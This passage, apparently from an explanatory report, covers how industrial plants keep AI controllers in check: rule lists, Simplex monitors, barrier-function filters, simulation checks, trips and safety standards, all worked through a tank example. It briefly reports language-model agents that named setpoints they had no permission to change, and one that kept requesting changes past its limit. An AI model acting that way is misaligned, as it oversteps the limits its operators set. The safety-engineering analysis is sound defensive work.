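The most widely applicable lesson is to enforce limits outside the AI instead of relying on training to instil them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and had its actions corrected afterwards. This controller caused far fewer temperature violations than one trained with penalties for them, and still saved substantial power. ENEOS's choice of task is also worth copying. The company chose a job that people were already doing by hand, so it had a fallback from the first day.

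Smolaks reports that Vigilent, which has sold machine-learning controls for cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage because its fail-safes turn the cooling fully on if the AI has a problem. Full cooling wastes electricity but does not harm the servers. Not every system has such a safe fallback. A chemical reactor, for example, may have no setting that is safe in every condition, since more cooling can stall a reaction and let unreacted material build up.

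The limits were also easier to write because these AIs could only choose values for a fixed list of settings. A language-model agent can try to do something that isn't on the list, as Joo and Kim's agents did when they named setpoints they had no permission to change, so its limits have to specify which commands it may issue as well as how large each change may be.

Even at Yokkaichi, the fallback to manual control may weaken with time. ENEOS says it adopted the AI partly because experienced staff are retiring, and Yokogawa says it improves safety because highly experienced operators no longer have to control the column by hand around the clock. Operators who have only ever watched the AI will find manual control harder than those who were still moving the valves by hand in early 2022.

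## How automatic checks on an AI's actions work

Any plant that lets an AI control equipment without human approval needs automatic checks between the two. These checks can compare each command with a list of rules, switch to a trusted controller when the AI goes wrong, reduce commands that exceed a limit, or simulate a command before carrying it out. A rule list needs very little information about the plant, while a simulation needs a working model of it. A good model allows a stronger safety guarantee, but the guarantee fails if the model is wrong.

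Suppose a tank contains 7 cubic metres and the AI requests a net inflow of 0.25 cubic metres a minute. If nothing intervenes, the volume reaches the alarm level of 8 cubic metres after 4 minutes, the trip level of 9 after 8 minutes and the brim at 10 after 12 minutes.

### A list of rules on a single write path

The agents in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant could change a setpoint only through one piece of code. This code checked each command against an ordered list of rules before writing the value, reading it back and recording it.

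To check a command against its rules, the code needs the name of the setpoint, the old and new values, a clock and a record of past changes. It doesn't calculate any physics, so an engineer can read and test every line. It guarantees only that no command that breaks a listed rule will reach the controller.

Simple rules can restrict an agent considerably. In the temperature runs, one rule kept the supply air between 15 and 21°C, and another limited its total change to 3°C. Each degree of warming in the supply air raised the chamber's temperature by only 0.15 to 0.2°C, so the agents could warm the chamber by about 0.5°C. The target was a rise of 0.3 to 0.9°C. One agent kept requesting increases after reaching the limit, and the experimenters' software ended the run after five refusals in a row. The code enforced the 3°C limit without any model of the chamber, but whoever chooses such a limit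 needs to understand the chamber well. Nobody else changed a setpoint during the runs, so they did not test the rule about recent human changes.

A rule list also checks commands only when the AI sends them, but a plant can become unsafe between commands. For example, the earlier rule for the tank allows a net inflow of up to 0.3 cubic metres a minute but no filling above 7.5 cubic metres. The AI's request to fill the tank passes when it holds 7 cubic metres. Two minutes later the volume reaches 7.5, but the AI has sent no new command for the code to refuse, so the tank keeps filling. To prevent this, the code would have to recheck its rules on a timer and have a safe command ready to send if a rule is broken.

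The list is also useless if the AI can reach the equipment another way, such as through a maintenance login. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) likewise say in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that a safety unit supervising less trusted software can hold that software in a safe state only if the unit handles all of the software's communication with the rest of the system.

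### Switching to a trusted controller

Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh so that plants could change their control software without stopping. They describe a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager opposed the change because the last attempt to modify the control programs had shut the process down. With Simplex, a new program can run the plant with an older, trusted one as a backup. In demonstrations, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to insert any bug into a program that was balancing an upright pendulum, and they report that control never became worse than before.

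The architecture has an untrusted controller, which can be an AI, a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify, and a monitor that determines which of them controls the plant. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. A simple check then goes through the result once to test whether it is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program does the sorting instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

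Checking a control command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the trusted controller could handle the state that the command would lead to, and allow the command if so. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

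In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define these conditions exactly. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller could take over from it and keep the plant safe indefinitely, and the recoverable region is the set of all such states. This region is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 100 kilometres an hour from ten metres away is in a safe state because it has not yet hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no driver could stop the car in time.

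The monitor therefore has to switch to the trusted controller while recovery is still possible, and because it checks only at intervals, it has to switch one interval early. Suppose the tank's trusted controller closes the inlet, which takes two minutes, and that in the worst case the net inflow stays at 0.25 cubic metres a minute until the valve shuts, adding 0.5 cubic metres. To stay within the limit of 9, the trusted controller has to take over by 8.5 cubic metres, the edge of the recoverable region at this rate of filling. If the monitor checks once a minute, the tank can gain 0.25 cubic metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at any reading above 8.25. At 8.4 the tank is still recoverable, but after one more minute under the AI it would hold 8.65, and it would reach 9.15 by the time the valve closed.

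Yang and colleagues' monitor does this calculation for plants in general. At each check, it uses the plant's state and the AI's current command to work out every state the plant could reach before the next check. The AI keeps control only if none of those states is unsafe and the trusted controller could recover from every state possible at the end of the interval. This provably works because the plant starts in a recoverable state, and each check either ensures that it will be in one at the next check or hands over to the trusted controller. The proof requires the AI's command to stay fixed between checks but does not depend on how the AI chose it, so engineers could replace the AI without redoing the proof.

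The cooling trials at Trane's two sites used a looser version of Simplex, in which the rule-based controller took over only after a breach instead of before it. Waiting for a breach is reasonable when the result is chilled water that is briefly a little too warm, but not when it is an overflowing tank.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system around a small neural network that balances a real pendulum. They could not calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they approximated it with a smaller ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). They used the ellipsoid to give every state an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor runs every two milliseconds and switches to the trusted controller if the index reaches 1 or the network's output is late. It returns control to the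 network only when the index is below 0.1, because switching back sooner could make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor should test the predicted next state, since a single bad command could put the pendulum beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and they saw no such failure in their experiments. To test the estimate, they simulated states along the ellipsoid's edge while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 percent, and the trusted controller recovered from all of them. This is good evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but, as they note, sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

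In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out that the safety guarantees also depend on verifying the trusted controller, which many Simplex designs just assume is correct. But verification methods are cautious, so the region that engineers can prove recoverable is often smaller than the real one, and the monitor interrupts the AI unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these interruptions by continuing the proof while the system runs. When a command would take the plant outside the proven region, the trusted controller takes over, and the software then tries to prove that the plant could have recovered. If the proof succeeds, the monitor permits that state next time.

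Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a plant behaves, so the original Simplex design no longer works for it. If the tank's inlet valve sticks open, the trusted controller cannot close it, so switching to that controller at 8.25 cubic metres does not help.

### Trimming the command

A safety filter leaves the AI in control but changes its command only as much as needed to keep the plant within limits. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much safety margin the plant has left. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory.

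Let x be the state of the plant and u the command. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the change that would happen anyway and g(x)u is the change due to the command. The function h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command. The gradient ∇h(x) measures how the margin responds to a small change in each part of the state. The engineer chooses the function α, which must be zero when the margin is zero and must increase with the margin. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all when it is zero.

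The basic idea dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a region if its motion does not carry it outwards at any point on the edge. The newer condition also applies inside the region, so the system slows down before it reaches the edge.

Of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI requested:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the condition above

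Here u_AI is the AI's command and ‖u − u_AI‖² is the squared distance between the two commands. If the AI's command already meets the condition, the smallest possible distance is zero and the command passes unchanged. Computers can solve this kind of problem very quickly. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch ran a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds.

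For the tank, the state is the volume V in cubic metres, and the command u is the net inflow in cubic metres a minute. The volume changes at the rate u, so f(x) is 0 and g(x) is 1. The margin is h = 9 − V, the space left below the trip, and it shrinks at the rate u. An engineer might choose α(h) = 0.1h, with 0.1 measured per minute. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also makes α proportional to the margin. The condition becomes −u ≥ −0.1 × (9 − V), or

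u ≤ 0.1 × (9 − V)

At 7 cubic metres the limit is 0.2, so the filter cuts the AI's request from 0.25 to 0.2. The limit falls to 0.1 at 8 cubic metres and to zero at 9. If the AI keeps requesting 0.25, the tank takes about 7 minutes to reach the alarm instead of 4. The tank holds about 8.3 cubic metres after 10 minutes and 8.9 after half an hour, and in theory it never quite reaches 9.

The factor of 0.1 determines how early the filter intervenes. With a factor of 0.5, the AI's request would pass unchanged until the tank held 8.5 cubic metres, and the filter would then have to cut the flow much faster. Wabersich and colleagues recommend early, gentle intervention where actuators are slow or measurements noisy. However, this restricts the AI somewhat even while the plant is still well within its limits.

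The filter also has to keep running, and the plant must be able to carry out its commands. If the filter sets a net inflow of 0.2 cubic metres per minute when the tank holds 7 cubic metres and then crashes, the tank reaches 9 cubic metres after ten minutes and continues to fill. If the inlet valve cannot close far enough to match the outflow, it may be unable to carry out any command that satisfies the condition.

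### When the formula does not match the tank

The filter controls the net inflow indirectly, by setting the inlet flow and allowing for the outflow. Suppose the outlet normally drains 0.5 cubic metres a minute and the filter's calculation uses that figure. To get a net inflow of 0.2, the filter sets the inlet to 0.7.

Suppose the outlet now blocks, so all 0.7 cubic metres a minute stay in the tank. The filter still reads the level and reduces the inlet flow as the tank fills, but it always lets in 0.5 cubic metres a minute too much. The volume passes 9 cubic metres after about 3.4 minutes, and without a working trip the tank would overflow after about 5.6 minutes. Every command would have passed the check, but the tank would overflow in less than half the time the AI's unfiltered request would have taken with a working outlet.

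A flow meter on the outlet would solve this problem, but the filter would then depend on the meter as well as the level gauge. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the standard conditions apply when the state is known, but a real filter has only measurements and estimates. If the gauge reads 0.5 cubic metres low, the filter lets the actual volume in the tank approach 9.5 cubic metres while the reading approaches 9.

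Small errors need not ruin the guarantee. Ames and colleagues show that if noise or an imperfect model pushes the plant outside the safe region, commands that meet the condition bring it back. In the tank, the limit on net inflow becomes negative above 9 cubic metres, which forces the tank to drain. If the disturbance persists, the guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the safe region, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). An unnoticed extra inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a minute would raise the level at which the tank settles from 9 to 9.5. An engineer who was sure that the error could not be larger could set the filter's limit at 8.5 to keep the tank from exceeding 9. The blocked outlet is an error ten times as large and would raise the settling level to 14 cubic metres, so the tank, which holds 10, would overflow.

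A filter is also harder to design for a whole plant than for a tank, because the tank has one limit and the Trane plants had dozens. Wabersich and colleagues say that when many limits interact, a single margin formula that remains valid is hard to find, or the formula becomes overcautious.

Even small changes to individual commands can have a large effect on how the system being controlled behaves. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes a filter that kept an aircraft's pitch rate, the speed at which its nose rises or falls, within limits. While the filter was intervening, it significantly changed how the aircraft responded, and the original controller's ability to tolerate disturbances was not generally preserved. Engineers therefore need to test the AI and the filter together.

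In reinforcement learning, a related device called a shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and can do so while a program is still learning. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that when a system has a limited number of distinct states, software can build the shield automatically from a model of the system and a formal safety rule. A shield depends on its model as much as a barrier filter does. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest combining shields with Simplex. The shield would handle individual bad actions, and the trusted controller would take over if the assumptions behind the AI's use no longer held.

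### Simulating the action first

A forward simulation check tests the AI's command on a copy of the system the AI controls. In the method described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026), the software copies the current state, simulates the proposed command for one time step, and checks the new state against the limits. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If any simulated state breaks a limit, the software rejects the command and carries out a fallback action, such as slowing down in the same lane. Otherwise, the command goes ahead.

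This kind of check can handle limits that are hard to write as a margin formula, but only if someone has included them. In Tsai and Hariri's simulated driving tests, faulty commands made the vehicle miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much of its fuel budget, often with no danger of a crash. A check that looked ahead only for driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the vehicle completed about 48 percent of its missions. It completed 73 percent when the check also covered the mission's requirements.

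For the tank, the software would start at 7 cubic metres and add 0.25 for each simulated minute. The simulated tank holds 8.25 cubic metres after five minutes and reaches the trip level of 9 after eight. A check that simulates only five minutes would therefore allow the command, while one that simulates ten would block it.

The five-minute check can still be safe if the software repeats it every minute. It would then refuse the AI's request once the tank held more than 7.75 cubic metres, which leaves the slow inlet valve enough time to close. A one-minute horizon would be too short, because the horizon has to cover both the wait until the next check and the time the fallback needs. At 8.7 cubic metres, the simulation predicts 8.95 and the command passes. The software refuses it a minute later, but the valve takes two minutes to close, by which time the tank could hold about 9.45. Alternatively,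 the software can require the simulation to end in a recoverable state, as Yang and colleagues' monitor does.

A very long horizon can cause safe commands to be rejected, because Tsai and Hariri's algorithm assumes that the command stays the same throughout. If the AI intended to fill the tank for three minutes and then stop, the volume would reach only 7.75, but a check with a ten-minute horizon would still reject the command. Predictions also become less certain further into the future.

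A single simulation follows only one possible future. If the outflow can vary, the software has to simulate the worst case or calculate every state the plant could reach. Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, which may leave too little time to act on the answer. The simulation also uses the same gauge reading and outflow figure as the filter, so if the outlet were blocked, it would predict a gentle rise while the real tank filled several times as fast.

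Some systems combine simulation with filtering. Wabersich and colleagues describe predictive safety filters. At every step, the filter searches for a command close to the AI's, after which the system is predicted to stay within its limits and end in a state already known to be safe. This gives the AI more freedom than a simple refusal, but takes considerably more computing.

### Who checks the checker

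The checks are software and can have bugs. Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify in the trusted part of a system: faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt it, it runs on time, and it works correctly despite the failures that the designers planned for. To achieve the first, Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network on one virtual machine, and the monitor, the trusted controller and the pendulum's motor control on another. The network could send its output to the second machine but had no direct access to the hardware.

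Keeping the check small also helps, because small programs are easier to verify formally. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification (a precise statement of what it should do) for every input the proof covers. This is very hard for a large AI system but quite practical for the tank's filter, which only does a subtraction, a multiplication and a comparison.

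The tools that produce proofs can make mistakes too. The program that Yang and colleagues used to find recoverable regions sometimes returns wrong answers because of numerical errors, so they checked its results with a second program, Z3, which searches for any state that would break the required conditions. In their water tank example, the first program took 1.1 seconds and Z3 took 0.2 seconds.

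AI has made proofs much less work to write. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs, for a RISC-V chip library, establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash from a memory error on any input up to a set size.

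Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks each step. According to Zheng and colleagues, trust rests on the specification and the checker. The checker rejects faulty proofs but will accept a correct proof of the wrong specification. For instance, a proof that the tank's filter never crashes would not show that it calculates the right limit.

Even a proof that the filter always applies the formula correctly would not establish that the tank's outlet is open, that the gauge is accurate or that the valve moves when the filter sends a command. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a driving system that fails to detect a pedestrian. Its later reasoning can all be formally correct and still rest on the false assumption that no pedestrian is there.

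Engineers have to fill this gap with measurements, both before the plant starts and while it runs. In the first minute after the outlet blocks, the filter's model predicts that the tank will gain about 0.2 cubic metres, while the gauge shows a gain of nearly 0.7. A monitor that compared the two could reject the model more than two minutes before the tank reached 9 cubic metres. Engineers would have to use tests to decide how large a mismatch should trigger a rejection, and Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold chosen this way does not provide a formal guarantee. The comparison would also miss a gauge that always reads 0.5 cubic metres low, because the changes it shows would still be correct.

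## The view that protection must be separate from the AI

A blocked outlet, a gauge that reads low or an inlet valve that sticks open can each defeat a check that relies on the same readings and valves as the AI. A trip with its own gauge and fast valve would stop the tank from filling past 9 cubic metres in all three cases. It acts only on the level, regardless of the AI, the outflow or the command.

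Functional safety engineers, who design such trips, assume that whatever controls a process will sometimes be wrong. They conclude that the last protection must not share the controller's sensors, logic or assumptions. They apply this to human operators and ordinary control loops as well, so their argument does not depend on AI being unusually unreliable. It also does not settle whether a person should approve the AI's commands. ENEOS, for example, let its AI move valves without approval but kept the existing interlocks active. The view does rule out removing a trip because a more capable controller makes it seem unnecessary.

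### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Hospitals had installed only 11 of them, but between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but its designers had added it to a machine that could already run without one. The Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine safe. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave more of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware.

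The two models shared some software. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same programming error that contributed to deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until after the accidents. The machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference in harm is hard to explain without referring to the interlocks.

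The Therac-25's dose sensors also failed. A high-current beam that the machine had not spread out overwhelmed them, so they indicated a low dose. Any software check that used those readings would have passed the overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After a clinic reported a possible overdose, AECL replied early in 1986 that an overdose was impossible.

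The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation level is unsafe. Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that the agency could not be certain that every software problem had been found, but was confident that the added hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophe. Supporters of separate protection likewise argue that engineers do not have to find every fault in an AI controller if something else limits the harm.

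In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson writes that engineers still often replace hardware backups and interlocks with software, and that software often controls the backups that remain.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Under both, a team starts with a hazard analysis to work out what could cause harm, how bad it would be and what prevents it.

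The best remedy is to design the hazard out. If the vessel supplying the tank held only 2 cubic metres, no command could make it overflow a tank that already contained 7. Engineers handle the remaining risk with safety functions, each of which protects against a specific hazardous event by bringing the plant to a safe state or keeping it there. The tank's safety function closes the inlet when the level reaches 9 cubic metres.

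Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how reliable it must be. How that reliability is measured depends on how often the function has to act. Each such occasion is called a demand, and a "low demand" function faces no more than one a year.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | Higher demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
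| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

To qualify for a level, a trip must have a low enough failure probability, and the standards also require disciplined specification, design and checking. This is because a mistake in the trip's program would be present on every demand, however reliable the hardware.

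A trip spends most of its life idle, so a fault such as a seized valve can stay hidden until the day the plant needs it. Staff look for hidden faults with proof tests, for example by raising the level signal on purpose and confirming that the valve closes. If dangerous faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test every T years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then about

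PFD ≈ λT / 2

If the tank's trip develops one dangerous fault in 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year, and testing it yearly gives a probability of 1 in 100. Testing every two years would double that to 1 in 50.

Fail-safe design makes some faults harmless. For example, a spring can close the trip valve unless air pressure holds it open. A loss of air or power then stops the inflow, though this design also causes occasional spurious trips.

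Maintenance staff sometimes bypass a trip, disabling it so that they can test or repair it while the plant runs. Bypassing the tank's trip for three and a half days a year disables it about 1 percent of the time, which doubles its overall probability of failure. IEC 61511 therefore requires plants to control who can set a bypass and to have other protection in place while it lasts. An AI that could set a bypass would no longer be separate from the protection.

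The standards also require plants to put every modification through their change management procedure. A retrained model is a modification even if nobody has touched the code. Engineers in the Trane trials retrained their model every day, which would be far too often for a full safety review each time. Separate protection makes frequent retraining more manageable, because the review of the trip remains valid as long as the new model stays within the assumptions of the hazard analysis.

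### Four ways a setpoint change can be unsafe

Most accidents involving software, Leveson argues, come from flawed requirements: the program did what its specification said, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for such gaps by asking how each control action could lead to harm, even if every component works as designed. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the AI's inflow setpoint would look like this:

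- The controller does not act when it needs to. The outlet blocks, and the AI leaves the setpoint where it is.
- The controller takes an action that is itself hazardous. The AI raises the inflow when the tank already holds 8.8 cubic metres.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The AI increases the inflow before another controller has opened the outlet.
- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long. The AI means to fill the tank at 0.25 cubic metres a minute for 3 minutes, but its connection drops and the setpoint stays in force for 12, which takes the tank from 7 cubic metres to the brim.

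Analysts then identify possible causes of each of these, such as a stale reading or a command that never reached the valve, and write requirements to address them. For example, the flow controller might have to return to zero net inflow if it receives nothing from the AI for two minutes.

A list of rules for commands does not help when the AI fails to send a necessary command. A trip triggered by the tank's level works in all four cases, because the tank fills whichever mistake the AI has made.

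### Adding up the layers

Process engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate whether a plant has enough protection. They multiply the frequency of an event that could start an accident by the probability that each layer fails to stop it.

Suppose the AI sends one setpoint a year that would overflow the tank if nothing intervened. Operators fail to respond to the alarm in time on 1 occasion in 10, and the trip fails on 1 in 100. The expected frequency of overflows is

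1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

or one overflow in 1,000 years. That may sound safe, but a company with 1,000 such tanks would expect an overflow every year. If the liquid is toxic, the company might set a target of one in 100,000 years, and the design would exceed it by a factor of 100.

Safety engineers would not count the AI's own check, even if it catches 99 out of 100 bad setpoints and would seem to close the gap exactly. Multiplying the layers' risk reductions is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the original error. Suppose one in five of the AI's bad setpoints results from a false gauge reading that the check also relies on. The check catches 99 percent of the others but none of these, so it lets through about 21 percent of all bad setpoints. That reduces the risk by a factor of about 5 instead of 100, and the plant would rarely know in advance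 what proportion of bad setpoints the check would miss this way.

The supplier may also be counting the check twice. If the estimate of one bad setpoint a year came from commands that reached the plant, it already includes the effect of the check.

Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective layer in its ordinary control system, and the layer must be independent of whatever caused the problem. Even the full tenfold reduction would leave the tank's risk at ten times its target. To claim more, the company would have to build the check to the standard's requirements for safety systems, with its own gauge, logic and valve, which would make it a second trip.

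The alarm has to be independent too. If it uses the AI's gauge, a false low reading both misleads the AI and keeps the alarm silent. If all the AI's dangerous setpoints came from such readings, only the trip would still protect the tank, which would overflow once in 100 years.

A second trip that also fails 1 time in 100 would meet the tank's target of one overflow in 100,000 years, but only if the two trips fail independently. Two identical level switches in the same sticky liquid may well jam at the same time, which is a common-cause failure, where one fault disables several protections. If 5 percent of each switch's failures also disable the other, the probability that both fail is about 0.0006 instead of 0.0001, and the tank overflows about once in 17,000 years. Engineers therefore prefer to combine different kinds of instrument, such as a float and a radar gauge.

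Leveson distrusts calculations like these. In every software-related accident Leveson had studied over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Such assessments tend to omit whatever is hard to quantify, as AECL's did. For the tank, the least reliable figure is the estimate of one dangerous setpoint a year, because a newly trained model has no failure record and the next version may behave differently. Leveson would rather design for the worst case, which here means a trip that still works if the AI is wrong much more often than expected.

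### When the AI errs 20 times a year

An AI that sends a command every five minutes, as Google's cooling system does, sends about 105,000 a year. If 20 of them are dangerous, that is about 1 in 5,000, an error rate many people would consider excellent. Operators still miss 1 in 10 of the resulting alarms, so there are now two demands a year on the trip, and the low-demand measure no longer applies.

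The trip's failure probability of 1 in 100 assumes that a yearly proof test will usually find a hidden fault before the next demand. With two demands a year, a demand is more likely to come before the test. Engineers then have to use the trip's dangerous failure rate, which is 0.02 a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, and falls within SIL 1. They assume that each dangerous failure leads to an overflow, so they expect one overflow every 50 years, which is 2,000 times the target rate.

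The old multiplication, 20 × 0.1 × 0.01, happens to give the same answer, but it overestimates overflows when dangerous commands are more frequent. With 200 dangerous commands a year, it would give one overflow every 5 years, even though the trip develops a dangerous fault only once every 50 years.

An AI can make a plant less safe without changing its protection system, by triggering it more often. The AI's own checks can reduce the number of demands that reach the trip, even if engineers cannot count those checks as protection. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed, so a plant that has just let its AI act directly could find out within months whether the AI is using the trip as a routine control.

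### AI inside the protection or outside it

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

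The report gives an example classification based on how close the AI is to the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system, like a neural network that decides from a camera image when to trip the tank. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the safety system, perhaps to write its code. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, the AI is segregated and its behaviour controlled well enough to prevent any effect on the safety function.

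Under this classification, an AI that chooses the tank's inflow is at level C even if it shares no wiring with the trip, because its mistakes create demands on the trip. To reach level D, a plant would also have to restrict the AI's behaviour, for instance by giving it a separate pump too small to overfill the tank.

The report also sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

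At levels A to C, TR 5469 has no suitable set of requirements for Class III and allows learning only during development. At level D, engineers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards whatever the class, and the AI may keep learning in use. A company with a large neural network that it cannot verify therefore has a strong reason to keep the network away from the safety function. TR 5469 itself suggests a design change that separates the risks from the AI's influence, which would move a hard-to-test system to level C.

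The report allows a monitor to use AI, provided engineers consider how independent it is from the system it watches. Two networks trained on the same data may share a blind spot, so the report recommends different teams, training data, hardware and sensors for each. It also warns that a crude limit on the AI's output can leave the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter, which would waste the benefit of using AI.

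A technical report only informs, but ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the guidance covers AI within a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Committees for AI and functional safety are writing the series together. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part reached the committee draft stage, and national bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on it. A committee draft can still change considerably before publication.

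### What EU machinery law will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers equipment such as industrial robots and presses. Under the regulation, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and companies must keep the data for a year.

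The rules are stricter when machine learning performs the safety function. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery and components that a third party must assess before sale. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety, one for separate safety components and the other for systems embedded in a machine. If a robot's AI chooses the fastest path and a conventional light curtain stops the robot when someone approaches, the AI should not place the robot in either category. It probably would if it also decided when a person is too close.

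The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, so the boundary is uncertain. Manufacturers could disagree about whether a network that learned from data in the factory but has not changed since counts as self-evolving.

European Union law also separates protection from the remote human supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state.

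The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Machinery Regulation before it took effect. The amendment removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. The rest of the Regulation still applies from January 2027.

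The amendment also says that AI used only to optimise performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The British government expects few current machines to meet the high-risk threshold, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a paper from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning, because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once did. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, is calmer. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, but the effect will depend on the rules the Commission writes. EUROGIP's reading fits the text better, though until those rules apply, machinery law will cover AI in less detail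 than the AI Act would have.

### Hazards that no instrument measures

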